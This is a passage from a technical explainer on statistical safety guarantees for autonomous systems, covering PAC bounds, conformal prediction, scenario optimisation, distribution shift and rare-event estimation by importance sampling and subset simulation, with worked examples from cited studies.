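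The 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. For a particular sample, there is about a 46% chance that the violation probability is above 1%. A PAC guarantee requires a higher threshold. With 2,062 calibration runs, the engineer can set the threshold at the highest score. The violation probability then exceeds 1% only if no calibration score is among the highest 1% of possible scores, which again has a probability below 0.99²⁰⁶², or one in a billion.

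### How the guarantees are related

The number 2,062 came up again because finding the threshold is a scenario problem with one variable. The threshold is the smallest value that is at least as high as every remaining score once the k highest are discarded. O'Sullivan and colleagues used this to derive the guarantees of conformal prediction from those of scenario optimisation. They also derived the average violation probability of scenario problems from conformal prediction. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the second derivation to methods that discard runs, and describes the benefit as mainly interpretive.

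*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, April 2026) compared all three methods and corrected an error in earlier work by Lin and Bansal, who tested learned safe regions on random states. Conformal prediction requires choosing α before seeing the scores, but Lin and Bansal counted k unsafe states among N samples and then set α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), so α depended on the same data as the threshold.

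A guarantee that uses the observed count must be proved for every possible count at once. K runs have K + 1 possible counts, and each gets an equal share, β/(K + 1), of the allowed chance of error, β. For 1,500 runs and a β of one in a billion, each share is about one in 1.5 trillion. The resulting bound is always looser than the holdout bound from the same runs.

The error affects Lin and Bansal's derivation more than their results. Their final formula is the same binomial bound the holdout method uses, so it is valid for any region chosen before sampling.

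Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak compared holdout and conformal prediction on the Duffing oscillator. They fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 runs, tested it on new ones, and averaged the results over 50 trials. With 1,500 test runs, the error bound was 0.0226 by holdout and 0.0280 by conformal prediction. With 15,000, the bounds were 0.0073 and 0.0084. A holdout bound of 0.0226 corresponds to about five violations in 1,500 runs, or 0.3%, so most of the bound comes from requiring extremely high confidence. The comparison also puts conformal prediction at a disadvantage, because a user who decides in advance how many calibration runs to leave outside the set avoids the penalty.

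Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation return the same set, with the same binomial bound, whenever they discard the same number of scores. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak's theorem for this equivalence is less convincing, because it requires conformal prediction's average error rate to equal the PAC bound. The two can't be equal at high confidence, since the bound has to be higher than the average to allow for unlucky samples. For 1,047 runs and a β of one in a billion, their formula gives an error rate of 0.000023, which is impossible to achieve because it would require discarding −1 runs.

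Their experiment set both numbers to 5%. With 1,047 runs, conformal prediction left 51 outside the ellipsoid and reduced its volume by 3.2, while scenario optimisation discarded 6 and reduced the volume by 0.2. The target for conformal prediction was 5% on average, while the target for scenario optimisation was at most 5% with near certainty. Part of the gap arose because scenario optimisation used a simplified formula for the number of runs to discard. The exact binomial calculation would have allowed 15. With 72,347 runs, the two sets were nearly identical.

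Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak recommend the holdout method for getting a tight bound on an existing set, and scenario optimisation for producing a set and its guarantee together. They consider conformal prediction useful for improving a poor set, though scenario optimisation with one variable can make the same adjustment.

### Why missing little probability can mean missing a lot of space

Runs of the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³ settle at either 1 or −1. If only 0.01% of starts lead to −1, there is an 81% chance that 2,062 runs include none of them, and a small interval around 1 then passes the holdout test. The resulting guarantee is correct, since the violation probability is 0.0001. But the interval misses reachable states two units away, which could be the unsafe ones.

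Liu and colleagues (July 2026) studied how many runs it takes to locate the whole reachable set to within a distance r. This means that every reachable state is within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate is within r of a reachable one. Their analysis has three conditions:

- The starting set has the same volume as a ball of radius R, and no thin spikes. More precisely, a ball of radius r₀ can touch any point of its boundary from the inside.
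- The rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Two runs can then separate by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T.
- Every part of the starting set has a density of at least some fixed fraction of the uniform density.

Under these conditions, random sampling will eventually find every part of the reachable set, but the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, n. Liu and colleagues proved that if

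N < (e^(LT) · R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

then for any method of estimating the set from N independent final states, there is some system for which the error exceeds r with a probability above δ. (The theorem also requires R to be at least 4r₀ and r to be small enough compared with r₀.)

If LT = 1, R/r = 10 and the chance of failure is 5%, the formula gives 7.39 × 100 × 2.30 / 8, or about 210 samples, in two dimensions. In six dimensions, it gives 403 × 1,000,000 × 2.30 / 128, or about 7.3 million. By contrast, showing that the violation probability is below 1% takes 2,062 fresh runs in both cases.

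The proof uses two starting sets, each a large ball with a small hole in a different place. The motion enlarges each hole to a radius of slightly more than 2r, so no single estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. The two cases differ only in runs that start where one of the sets has its hole. In the example, such runs make up about 0.5% of the total in two dimensions and 0.00002% in six.

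The true requirement may be much higher than the lower bound. Liu and colleagues also give an upper bound, a number of runs that is always enough to get within r of every reachable state. With uniform starts, it is about 160,000 in two dimensions and 58 trillion in six. They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. This is true for a fixed number of dimensions, but the ratio between the bounds grows more than eightfold with each added dimension.

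But these are worst cases, and many systems are easier. A controller that keeps runs close together can prevent most of the separation that e^(LT) allows. The lower bound is also for methods that see only the final states. An engineer usually knows the starting set, and in the proof, knowing it would reveal which of the two balls was the right one.

The exponential growth remains, however, even when the engineer knows the starting set and chooses the starts. In 2025, Dietrich and colleagues considered how far the estimated set would have to be enlarged to turn a PAC guarantee into one that holds with certainty. Suppose the starts fill a ball of radius 1, and moving the start by some distance changes how far outside the estimated set a run ends by at most L times that distance. If 1% of the starts lead outside, they could all lie in a single ball, with the worst violation at its centre. To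 cover that case, the estimated set has to grow by 0.1L in two dimensions, 0.46L in six and 0.70L in thirteen. Reducing the required growth to a small amount γ in n dimensions takes on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ runs, even if the engineer chooses every start. An engineer who knows L can also get a worst-case enclosure directly, by spacing the starts evenly and adding a margin around each result.

### Searching for the extremes

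The lower bound of Liu and colleagues covers only independent samples, so choosing each start based on earlier runs might still give better results. They tested this with adversarial sampling, which Lew and Pavone introduced in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020). The method begins with random runs, then repeatedly shifts each start in the direction that moves its final state away from the centre of the final states found so far. It takes the convex hull of all the final states as the estimate.

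Lew and Pavone proved that the convex hull of the sampled states approaches that of the true reachable set as the number of random runs grows, but they did not show how many runs are needed. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, later derived accuracy bounds for a padded hull built from a limited number of runs. Neither result deals with gaps in the reachable set, which a convex hull fills in.

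Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds two state variables, an angle and a speed. The table shows how many times more runs it takes to halve the error, calculated from the trends they fitted. It also shows how much lower the error was with adversarial sampling at 3,000 runs.

| State variables | Extra runs to halve the error, random | Extra runs to halve the error, adversarial | Error reduction at 3,000 runs |
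| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times | 39% |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times | 36% |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times | 31% |

Adversarial sampling helped at every size, but both methods still became much less efficient as the number of variables grew. The experiment can't show that every adaptive method would lose efficiency this way. With only three runs, adversarial sampling's error was 5% higher for the three-link arm and 3% higher for the four-link arm, perhaps because the search concentrated on a few extreme directions.

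The method also requires information about how the final state responds to small changes in the initial state. Many black-box simulators don't supply this, and estimating it takes extra runs. Adversarial runs are also not independent, so they can't provide the evidence for a PAC guarantee. An engineer can still use them to build a set and then test that set on fresh random runs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

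A PAC guarantee for a set doesn't show which states inside it are likely. If all the unsafe states are outside the set, the probability of ending in one is at most ε. If some are inside, the guarantee gives no useful limit on the risk. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x², the state has zero probability of being outside [0, 0.5] at t = 1, but the risk was 1/3 or 1/9, depending on the starting distribution.

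The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of starts and disturbances that produced the samples. Liu and colleagues showed that this distribution can greatly affect how accurately an estimator finds the edges of a reachable set. They drew starts from a disc of radius 1, which the motion stretched to 2.7 times its width in one direction. After a million runs, one estimator was off by 0.007 when the starts were uniform, but by 0.18 when their density fell steeply to zero at the edge of the disc. The reachable set was the same in both cases. The holdout method would hardly penalise the larger error, because very few runs from the second distribution end near the edge.

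A change in the starting distribution can therefore undo a guarantee even if the system stays the same. Suppose an engineer samples dx/dt = −x² with the starting density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1], and estimates the reachable set at t = 1 as [0, 0.474]. The 1% of runs that start above 0.9 end outside this set. If the starting points later become uniform on [0, 1], 10% of runs will end outside it.

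## What if the learned model or the assumed starting distribution is wrong?

A risk estimate for a real vehicle often depends on a learned surrogate, a simulator and an assumed starting distribution, and any of them can be wrong. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x² with uniform starts, the probability that x is at least 0.4 at t = 1 is 1/3. Each kind of error changes the answer:

- The surrogate may differ from the system it stands in for. The two-cell network described earlier gave a risk of 0.28 when traced back to the starting states.
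- The simulator may differ from the world. If the real drag is 20% weaker, so that dx/dt = −0.8x², the risk is 0.41.
- The assumed starts may differ from the real ones. If slow starts are more common, with density 2(1 − x), the risk is 1/9.

An engineer can measure the surrogate's error by running the simulator again. Measuring the other two errors takes evidence from the real system.

### How small errors grow

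A surrogate that predicts one short step at a time uses each prediction as the input for the next, so an early error can grow. As before, L limits how quickly nearby states can separate, so an error made at a single moment can grow by a factor of up to e^(LT) over a time T. If the surrogate's rate of change is off by at most ε throughout, the gap between the predicted and true states grows at a rate of at most L times the gap, plus ε. After a time T, the gap is at most

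ε · (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

For example, suppose L is 1 per second and the surrogate's velocities are off by up to 1 centimetre per second. The predicted position can be off by 1.7 centimetres after one second and by 1.5 metres after five.

In many systems, errors stay far below this limit. For dx/dt = −x² on [0, 1], errors shrink because the motion brings nearby states closer together, but L is 2, so e^(LT) allows an early error to grow 7.4-fold by t = 1.

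The limit also depends heavily on how well one knows L. In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues (2026) needed an upper bound on how much one time step can stretch distances in a neural-network model of a tractor and trailer. A crude calculation from the network's weights gave 1.647, a more careful one gave 1.210, and a numerical estimate of the true value was 1.105. Over the test's roughly 90 steps, an error could grow by a factor of up to about 3 × 10¹⁹ under the first figure, 28 million under the second and 8,000 under the third.

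### Enlarging the surrogate's reachable set

One way to avoid this build-up is to predict the whole run at once. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), train a network that takes a starting state and outputs every later state, at the cost of longer training. They then correct for the network's remaining error:

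1. Compute a set that contains every trajectory the network can predict from the allowed starts, using a worst-case tool for neural networks.
2. Simulate fresh calibration runs and give each one a score that measures the network's error.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose a threshold that a new run's score will exceed with at most a stated probability.
4. Enlarge the set to allow for every error up to the threshold.

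The score of a run is

R = max over j of αⱼ · |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|,

where j covers every state variable at every time step, x̂ⱼ is the network's prediction, and the weights αⱼ put different quantities on a common scale. Suppose the weights are 10 for position in metres and 0.5 for speed in metres per second. If the threshold is 1.5, the set grows by 0.15 metres in position and 3 metres per second in speed. A run that scores below the threshold must lie entirely inside the enlarged set, because its prediction was inside the original set and no error is larger than the enlargement.

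Taking the maximum also reduces the number of calibration runs needed when there are many time steps. A 2023 method by Hashemi, Lindemann, Deshmukh and another colleague calibrated each variable separately at each time step and combined the results with a union bound. A quadcopter with 12 variables and 100 time steps would need 1,200 separate guarantees. To keep the total violation probability below 0.01%, each guarantee could have only a one in 12 million chance of failing, which takes at least 24 million calibration runs. When they took the maximum to get a single score per run, Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000 runs.

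They also trained the network to minimise a high quantile of the score instead of the average squared error, adjusting the weights αⱼ at the same time. Minimising the average can leave a few very large errors, and these determine the threshold.

In the quadcopter test, training took about two hours. The threshold covered 99.99% of 300,000 fresh runs, and the enlarged set contained all 10,000 runs checked against it. However, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. With 20,000 calibration runs and a target of 0.01%, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the true violation probability has a 41% chance of exceeding the target.

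The same kind of margin can correct a probability. If the predicted state is within a distance r of the true one in all but a fraction ε of runs, then

P(true state is unsafe) ≤ P(predicted state is within r of the unsafe set) + ε.

For the two-cell network, calibration with ε = 0.01 would give a margin of about 0.065. The network predicts a state of at least 0.335 for starts above about 0.60, so the risk is at most 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. The true risk is 1/3, so this upper bound is valid, while the network's estimate of 0.28 is too low. The bound can never be lower than ε, so it is of little use for rare failures.

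### When the simulator differs from the world

Calibration runs from a simulator measure the surrogate's error only in the simulator. To extend the guarantee to the real system, Hashemi and colleagues assume a limit τ on the total variation distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If 5% of simulated runs fall outside a set and τ is 0.15, at most 20% of real runs fall outside it.

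The correction is therefore to calibrate more strictly. For 77% coverage with τ = 0.225, the set has to contain 99.5% of simulated runs. If τ is as large as the violation probability the user will accept, no threshold is strict enough.

Hashemi and colleagues tested this by making the noise 34% to 48% stronger than in the calibration runs. The table shows the share of new runs with scores below the threshold. The oscillator is a Van der Pol system run backwards in time, which makes it unstable.

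| System | Assumed limit τ | Measured shift | Coverage required | Without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 0.24 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.21 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The correction made a practical difference only for the oscillator, where it raised the share of runs inside the enlarged set from 56.5% to 95.9%. The quadcopter's sets contained every test run with or without the correction, because the worst-case calculation had already left a wide margin.

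The measured shifts are small because they compare only the distributions of scores, which is all the proof requires. The theorem, however, is stated in terms of the shift in whole trajectories, which must be close to 1 in these tests. A quadcopter run contains about 1,200 random disturbances, enough to tell the two noise levels apart almost every time. An engineer who estimated τ from whole trajectories would therefore conclude that no guarantee was possible.

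### Separating the noise from the model's error

A change in the starting distribution or the controller is easier to handle than a change in the noise. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model to recorded runs and predict each calibration run from its actual start and control inputs. The prediction error combines accumulated noise with the effect of model errors. In a linear system, the accumulated noise has the same distribution wherever the run starts and whatever the controller does. A new starting distribution or controller can therefore change only the part due to model errors, which is small if the model is good.

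The score is the largest prediction error along the run, measured in standard deviations. The method assumes independent runs and known bounds on the starting states and inputs, but needs no bound on the noise. It gives a PAC guarantee rather than an average one. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, 59 calibration runs are enough, however many time steps each run has.

The main test used a linear system with five state variables, five time steps and Gaussian noise. Huang and colleagues used 100 runs for training and 100 for calibration, and repeated the calibration 1,000 times. The share of runs below the threshold was under 95% in 3.7% of the repetitions, as the theory predicts, compared with 44.2% for ordinary conformal prediction.

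They then changed the starting states and the controller without recalibrating. The table compares their method with two methods that calibrate the states directly. One enlarges the model's reachable set just enough to contain the calibration runs, apart from the permitted outliers. The other scales a box around the recorded states without using a model.

| Test runs | Prediction error calibrated | Model's set calibrated | Box calibrated |
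| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Different controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and extreme input | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

Direct calibration fails because most calibration runs stay well inside the model's reachable set. Suppose the set is a metre wide and noise moves the state by up to 10 centimetres. Runs near the middle stay inside despite the noise, so calibration enlarges the set very little. Runs near the edge then often end up outside it.

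The extra coverage requires larger sets. After five steps, the set had 5.8 times the volume of the directly calibrated model's set, making it about 40% wider in each of the five directions. The sets were still smaller than those from the matrix-zonotope method described earlier, which encloses every model that fits the data. Even when given the true noise limit, that method produced sets with 2.6 times the volume for one kind of bounded noise and 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each direction, for another. However, the matrix-zonotope sets cover every possible noise sequence, while the calibrated sets need to cover only 95% of runs, so the comparison is uneven.

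The theorem covers only runs from the calibration distribution. Huang and colleagues extend it to any allowed start and controller by adding twice the largest possible model error to the threshold, but leave finding that error from data to future work. The coverage in the table is therefore an experimental result. For nonlinear systems, they fit a separate linear model at each time step. In a two-variable test, the sets contained 99.96% of runs, but a nonlinear model's error can change much more when the starts move to a new region.

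### Certifying a controller while training it

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal margins to train a controller as well as to check it. One network learns the dynamics and another learns the controller. The training rewards good performance and penalises any predicted state whose error margin overlaps the unsafe set. The true dynamics can be unknown and random, but the software has to observe the full state.

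After training, they calibrated the margins on 1,000 runs so that 90% of runs should stay within them throughout. They then checked 2,000 new starts. If v is the fraction of starts whose predicted path stays safe even with the margins added, the certified probability of safety is

(v − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95.

The 0.03 is the allowance for checking only a sample of starts, the 0.9 is the coverage of the margins, and the 0.95 is the confidence in the sample. Even if every start passes, the result is 0.83, so these settings can't certify a risk below 17%.

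The formula also assumes that the margins cover 90% of runs from every start, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over starts. Suppose half the starts pass the check, and the 10% of runs that leave their margins all come from that half. The check then guarantees safety for only 40% of runs, but the formula gives 45% because it multiplies 0.5 by 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.5 instead would give a valid lower bound.

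The seven test settings included a cart balancing a pole, lane following, drones, and a simulated car with 72 observed variables. Ma and colleagues judged the controllers by how long they could certify safety, not by the size of the sets. On the cart, their training method gave useful guarantees for at least 50 time steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five other methods did so beyond 20. In the drone tests, some controllers trained with other methods were certified safe for just as long, but only because they had learned to hover in place instead of flying to the target.

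### When the error is in the camera

Sometimes engineers know the dynamics well, and the uncertain part is a network that estimates the state from images. The network's errors often depend on where the system is. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calibrates a separate error limit for each one. The score for a region is the largest perception error while a run is inside it. The permitted failure probabilities of the regions add up to 5%, so by the union bound all the limits hold at once in at least 95% of runs. A worst-case tool then uses the limits as bounds on the perception error and computes the reachable set with Taylor models.

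The test of this method used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable set over 90 time steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a rival method that varies the error limit with time. The error limits held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, and the rival's held in 94.2%. With only two regions, the total width was about 9.5 to 9.8, much worse than the rival's.

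The smaller sets took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the larger ones. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool has to follow each case separately. Geng and colleagues also developed a way to merge similar cases, and report smaller sets than the competing tool's for a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar.

They describe the blur as a distribution shift because the perception network was trained on clear images. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. The guarantee covers a network in conditions it was not trained on, provided that someone has collected calibration data in those conditions.

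### Ambiguity sets

An engineer who doesn't fully trust an estimated distribution can calculate the highest risk under any distribution within a chosen distance of it. These distributions form an ambiguity set, and the chosen distance is its radius. The correction for simulator error uses an ambiguity set with total variation as the distance. The earlier bounds from a known mean and variance use a different ambiguity set, which contains every distribution with that mean and variance.

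The Wasserstein distance is a common alternative. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose every predicted state is at least 2 metres from an obstacle and the radius is 0.1 metres. At most 5% of the probability can then reach the obstacle, because moving 5% of it by 2 metres uses up the whole radius. A total variation radius of 0.05 would also allow 5%, however far away the obstacle was.

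Neither distance is always better. Suppose an engineer studying dx/dt = −x² assumes the starting density 2(1 − x) and calculates a risk of 1/9, but the true starting distribution is uniform, so the true risk is 1/3. The table shows the highest risk within each ambiguity set when its radius is just large enough to include the uniform distribution.

| Distance | Radius needed | Highest risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
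| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Wasserstein | 0.167 | 0.69 |

The Wasserstein bound is looser here because many starting points are just below 2/3, where a small move makes them dangerous. Either bound fails if the radius is too small. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the bound would be 0.21, below the real risk of 0.33.

### Planning with a radius computed from data

Figueiredo and colleagues use Wasserstein ambiguity sets to plan routes when the distributions of the starting state and the noise are unknown. Their software computes the radius from samples:

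1. Draw a box around some of the samples and divide it into a few cells, usually four.
2. Count how many of the remaining samples fall in each cell, and place that share of the probability at the cell's centre.
3. Calculate a range for each cell's true probability from its count.
4. Find the greatest distance between the estimate and any distribution that fits these ranges. This is the radius.

A separate limit covers the probability outside the box. To predict the next state, the software moves each centre through the dynamics, multiplies the radius by the Lipschitz constant of the step, and makes an allowance for the noise. To check for collisions, it moves probability into the obstacle from the centres nearest to it until it has used up the radius.

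The radius soon becomes too large to be useful, so the planner periodically simulates fresh samples up to a promising point on the route and computes a new, smaller radius there. On the tractor-trailer problem, successful plans had about 92 steps and restarted this way about ten times, or roughly once every nine steps. An error can grow about 5.6-fold between restarts, compared with 28-million-fold over the full plan without them.

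The planner had to keep the collision probability at each step below 5% and reach the target with at least 95% probability. It succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five problems with two to six state variables, with average planning times between 0.08 and 55.5 seconds. Without restarts, it never succeeded. Another planner, based on the padded convex hulls of Lew and colleagues, succeeded in 100%, 85% and 80% of trials on three problems and in none on the other two, with a limit of two minutes per trial. The plans from Figueiredo and colleagues had no collisions in 5,000 simulated runs.

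These tests involved little uncertainty because every run began from exactly the same state and the noise was tiny. In one 4-by-10-unit maze, the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 0.00001 units. The method also needed a good Lipschitz constant. For the tractor and trailer, using the crude value of 1.647 cut the success rate from 100% to 5%.

The software assumes the dynamics are known and uses them to simulate the fresh samples. Its ambiguity sets therefore cover errors in the distributions of the starting states and the noise, but not errors in the model. The test treated the tractor-trailer network as the real system, so it did not measure how well the plans would work on an actual truck.

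### Who chooses the distance

The method of Hashemi and colleagues requires the user to supply τ. They suggest estimating it from data, and in their tests they compared 300,000 runs from each of the two distributions. Someone with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the correction. A few hundred real runs can be enough for the holdout method described earlier.

The correction is more useful before any real runs exist, when it can be used to work out how large a shift a set can tolerate. A set that contains 99.5% of simulated runs will still contain at least 95% of real ones if the shift is no larger than 0.045. Engineers still have to judge whether the real shift is that small.

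In the method of Figueiredo and colleagues, the user chooses a confidence level and the software calculates the radius. The radius is evidence about the real system only if the samples come from real starts and real disturbances. If they come from a simulator, collecting more of them shrinks the radius but doesn't reduce the simulator's error. Real samples have a similar limit. For example, a radius calculated from summer flights accounts for the limited number of flights, but not for the stronger winds of winter.

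## How far can a very small estimated probability be trusted?

The smallest collision risk that Meng and colleagues published for their ground robot was about 0.0000035. An error of 0.001 would hardly matter for a risk of 1/3, but it is nearly 300 times the robot's risk. For rare failures, the useful measure is the relative error, the error divided by the true probability.

### Counting rare failures

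If a system fails with probability p, then N independent runs contain about Np failures, give or take √(Np). The relative error of a simple count, or plain Monte Carlo, is therefore about

1/√(Np).

Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The table shows what to expect when the true risk is 0.00005.

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Typical relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
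| 500 | 0.025 | 98% | 630% |
| 64,000 | 3.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 2,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |
| 50,000,000 | 2,500 | practically zero | 2% |

The risk was roughly this size in the earlier car experiment by Meng and colleagues. Counting was of no use there with fewer than 64,000 runs, as expected from the table. The learned density gave a nonzero estimate from 500 points, after training on 40,000 runs.

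A nonzero estimate may still be inaccurate. Interpolation can assign probability density to an obstacle that no run reaches. Counting collisions can also give a nonzero estimate by luck. If the true risk is 0.00005, a single collision in 500 runs gives an estimate of 0.002, which is 40 times too high.

Part of the advantage may also come from how the starts are sampled rather than from the network. The learned method draws starts uniformly and accounts for their probability afterwards, whereas the count draws them from a bell-shaped distribution that rarely produces extreme starts. One could do the same without the network by running the simulator from uniform starts and weighting each collision by the probability density of its start. Meng and colleagues compared their method only with plain counting, so the experiment doesn't show how much the network adds.

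### What a small KL divergence guarantees

The accuracy tests of 2021 used KL divergence, which averages over all states. Pinsker's inequality turns this average into a limit on the error in the probability of any event A:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.022. To guarantee an error below 0.0000035 in this way, the KL divergence would have to be about 0.00000000002.

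This is a worst case, because the inequality has to hold for events of every probability. A KL divergence of only 0.001 is enough to estimate a probability as 0.5 when it is really 0.522, but estimating it as 0.0000035 when it is really 0.022 requires a divergence of at least 0.17. If the estimate is 0.0000035 and the KL divergence from the true density is 0.001, a more exact calculation limits the true risk to about 0.00029, which is far below 0.022 but still 83 times the estimate. A KL divergence below about 0.0000014 would guarantee that the true risk is at most double this estimate.

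Measuring the KL divergence that precisely is difficult. The reference densities in 2021 used at most 100,000 test runs. If the risk is 0.0000035, there is a 70% chance that none of 100,000 runs is unsafe, and the measured average would then contain no direct evidence about the unsafe region.

A better test compares predicted and simulated probabilities for a series of increasingly rare events, such as coming within 2 metres, 1 metre and half a metre of an obstacle. Suppose the prediction is 5% too low for an event that happens in 1 run in 10, 20% too low at 1 in 100, and 50% too low at 1 in 1,000. The average accuracy could still look good, but the trend would be a reason to distrust the prediction at one in a million. With 100,000 runs, the count at 1 in 1,000 has a sampling error of about 10%, so the trend would be visible. Even perfect agreement would not rule out a different kind of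 failure that happens without near misses.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more runs from the dangerous part of the distribution, then weights each failure to correct for the oversampling. If p(x) is the real density of a disturbance and q(x) is the sampling density, called the proposal, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose a gust of wind follows a bell curve, and a drone hits a wall when the gust is more than 4 standard deviations above average. The true risk is 0.0000317, so counting would need 3.2 million runs for a relative error of 10%. Now draw the gusts from a bell curve centred at 4 instead of 0. About half of them cause a collision, and the weight of each is

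p(x)/q(x) = exp(8 − 4x).

A gust of exactly 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and a gust of 5 counts as 0.000006. Safe runs count as zero. Averaging these weights over all the runs estimates the same risk with a relative error of 10% after about 450 runs.

The proposal must not fall off too quickly, or rare draws far from its centre get enormous weights. With a bell-curve proposal centred at 4, the variance of the estimate is infinite if the standard deviation is below about 0.71. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) restricts its bell-curve proposals to guarantee a finite variance, but then refines them with a normalizing flow, after which the guarantee no longer formally applies.

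### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no proposal centred on the failures. As *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains, it replaces one rare event with a chain of more frequent ones, each contained in the last. For the drone, it works like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 random gusts and keep the 100 that bring the drone closest to the wall. These are above about 1.28 standard deviations.
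2. Make small random changes to the 100 gusts, rejecting any that drop below 1.28 and accepting the others by a rule that preserves their relative probabilities. Continue until there are 1,000 gusts above 1.28.
3. Keep the top 100 again, which are above about 2.33, and repeat. The next two levels are 3.09 and 3.72.
4. Count the share of gusts above 3.72 that also exceed 4. This is about 0.317.

The risk is the product of the shares, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317, or 0.0000317. The procedure takes about 4,600 runs. Its relative error is at least 20%, and can be higher because gusts derived from the same ancestor resemble each other. Counting would take about 800,000 runs to reach a relative error of 20%.

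The method needs a score that improves as a run gets closer to failure. If a failure happens suddenly, with no near misses around it, the early levels may discard the runs that would have led to it.

### When the sampler misses a way to fail

If there is a second wall on the other side of the drone, a gust below −4 also causes a collision, and the true risk doubles to 0.0000633. But a proposal centred at +4 produces a gust below −4 only once in about 1.6 quadrillion draws, so after 100,000 runs the estimate is still about 0.0000317, with a reported relative error of 0.7%.

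Importance sampling is still unbiased here: its estimates would average to the true risk over infinitely many repetitions. A gust below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, enough to make up for all the estimates that were too low, but in practice nobody will see one. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of sampler can give an estimate that is much too low while its reported error looks reasonable.

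They demonstrated the problem with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure and samples the next runs from it. In a two-dimensional test with two main failure regions, a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though the reported relative error was usually below 5%. A method similar to subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Using two bell curves solved the problem, but an engineer testing a black box doesn't know how many to use. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) found the same false confidence in further tests, and adding more bell curves helped only partly.

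Proposal distributions with heavier tails spread samples more widely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a test with three failure regions, in which the score changed abruptly near the third. A light-tailed proposal missed that region, which a heavy-tailed one was more likely to find.

Another precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents a few runs from dominating the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) goes further and proposes a PAC-style estimator, whose guarantee holds for a finite number of runs. But with 1,000 runs for the drone, only 100 would come from the real distribution, and the chance that at least one of them hits the second wall is 0.3%.

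Arief and colleagues instead trained a classifier to mark out a region containing every failure, and used the probability of landing in that region as an upper bound on the failure probability. In a car-following simulation, they needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimated that plain counting would take 3.7 months. The guarantee assumes that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as large in every component does too. A car that brakes hard only when its sensors disagree badly could violate this assumption, because a moderate sensor error might cause a crash where a larger one would trigger the brakes.

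### Learning the proposal

A disturbance that changes throughout a run is harder to sample than a single gust. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses an F-16 simulation in which each run has 200 time steps with six random sensor errors per step, or 1,200 random numbers. A run's weight is the product of its weights at each step, so small mismatches between the sampling distribution and the true one compound. A weight of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives the run a weight of about 17,000.

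Delecki and colleagues trained a network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. In the F-16 runs, it learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. The table shows the average size of the relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Failure probability | Plain counting | Cross-entropy method | Learned proposal |
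| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
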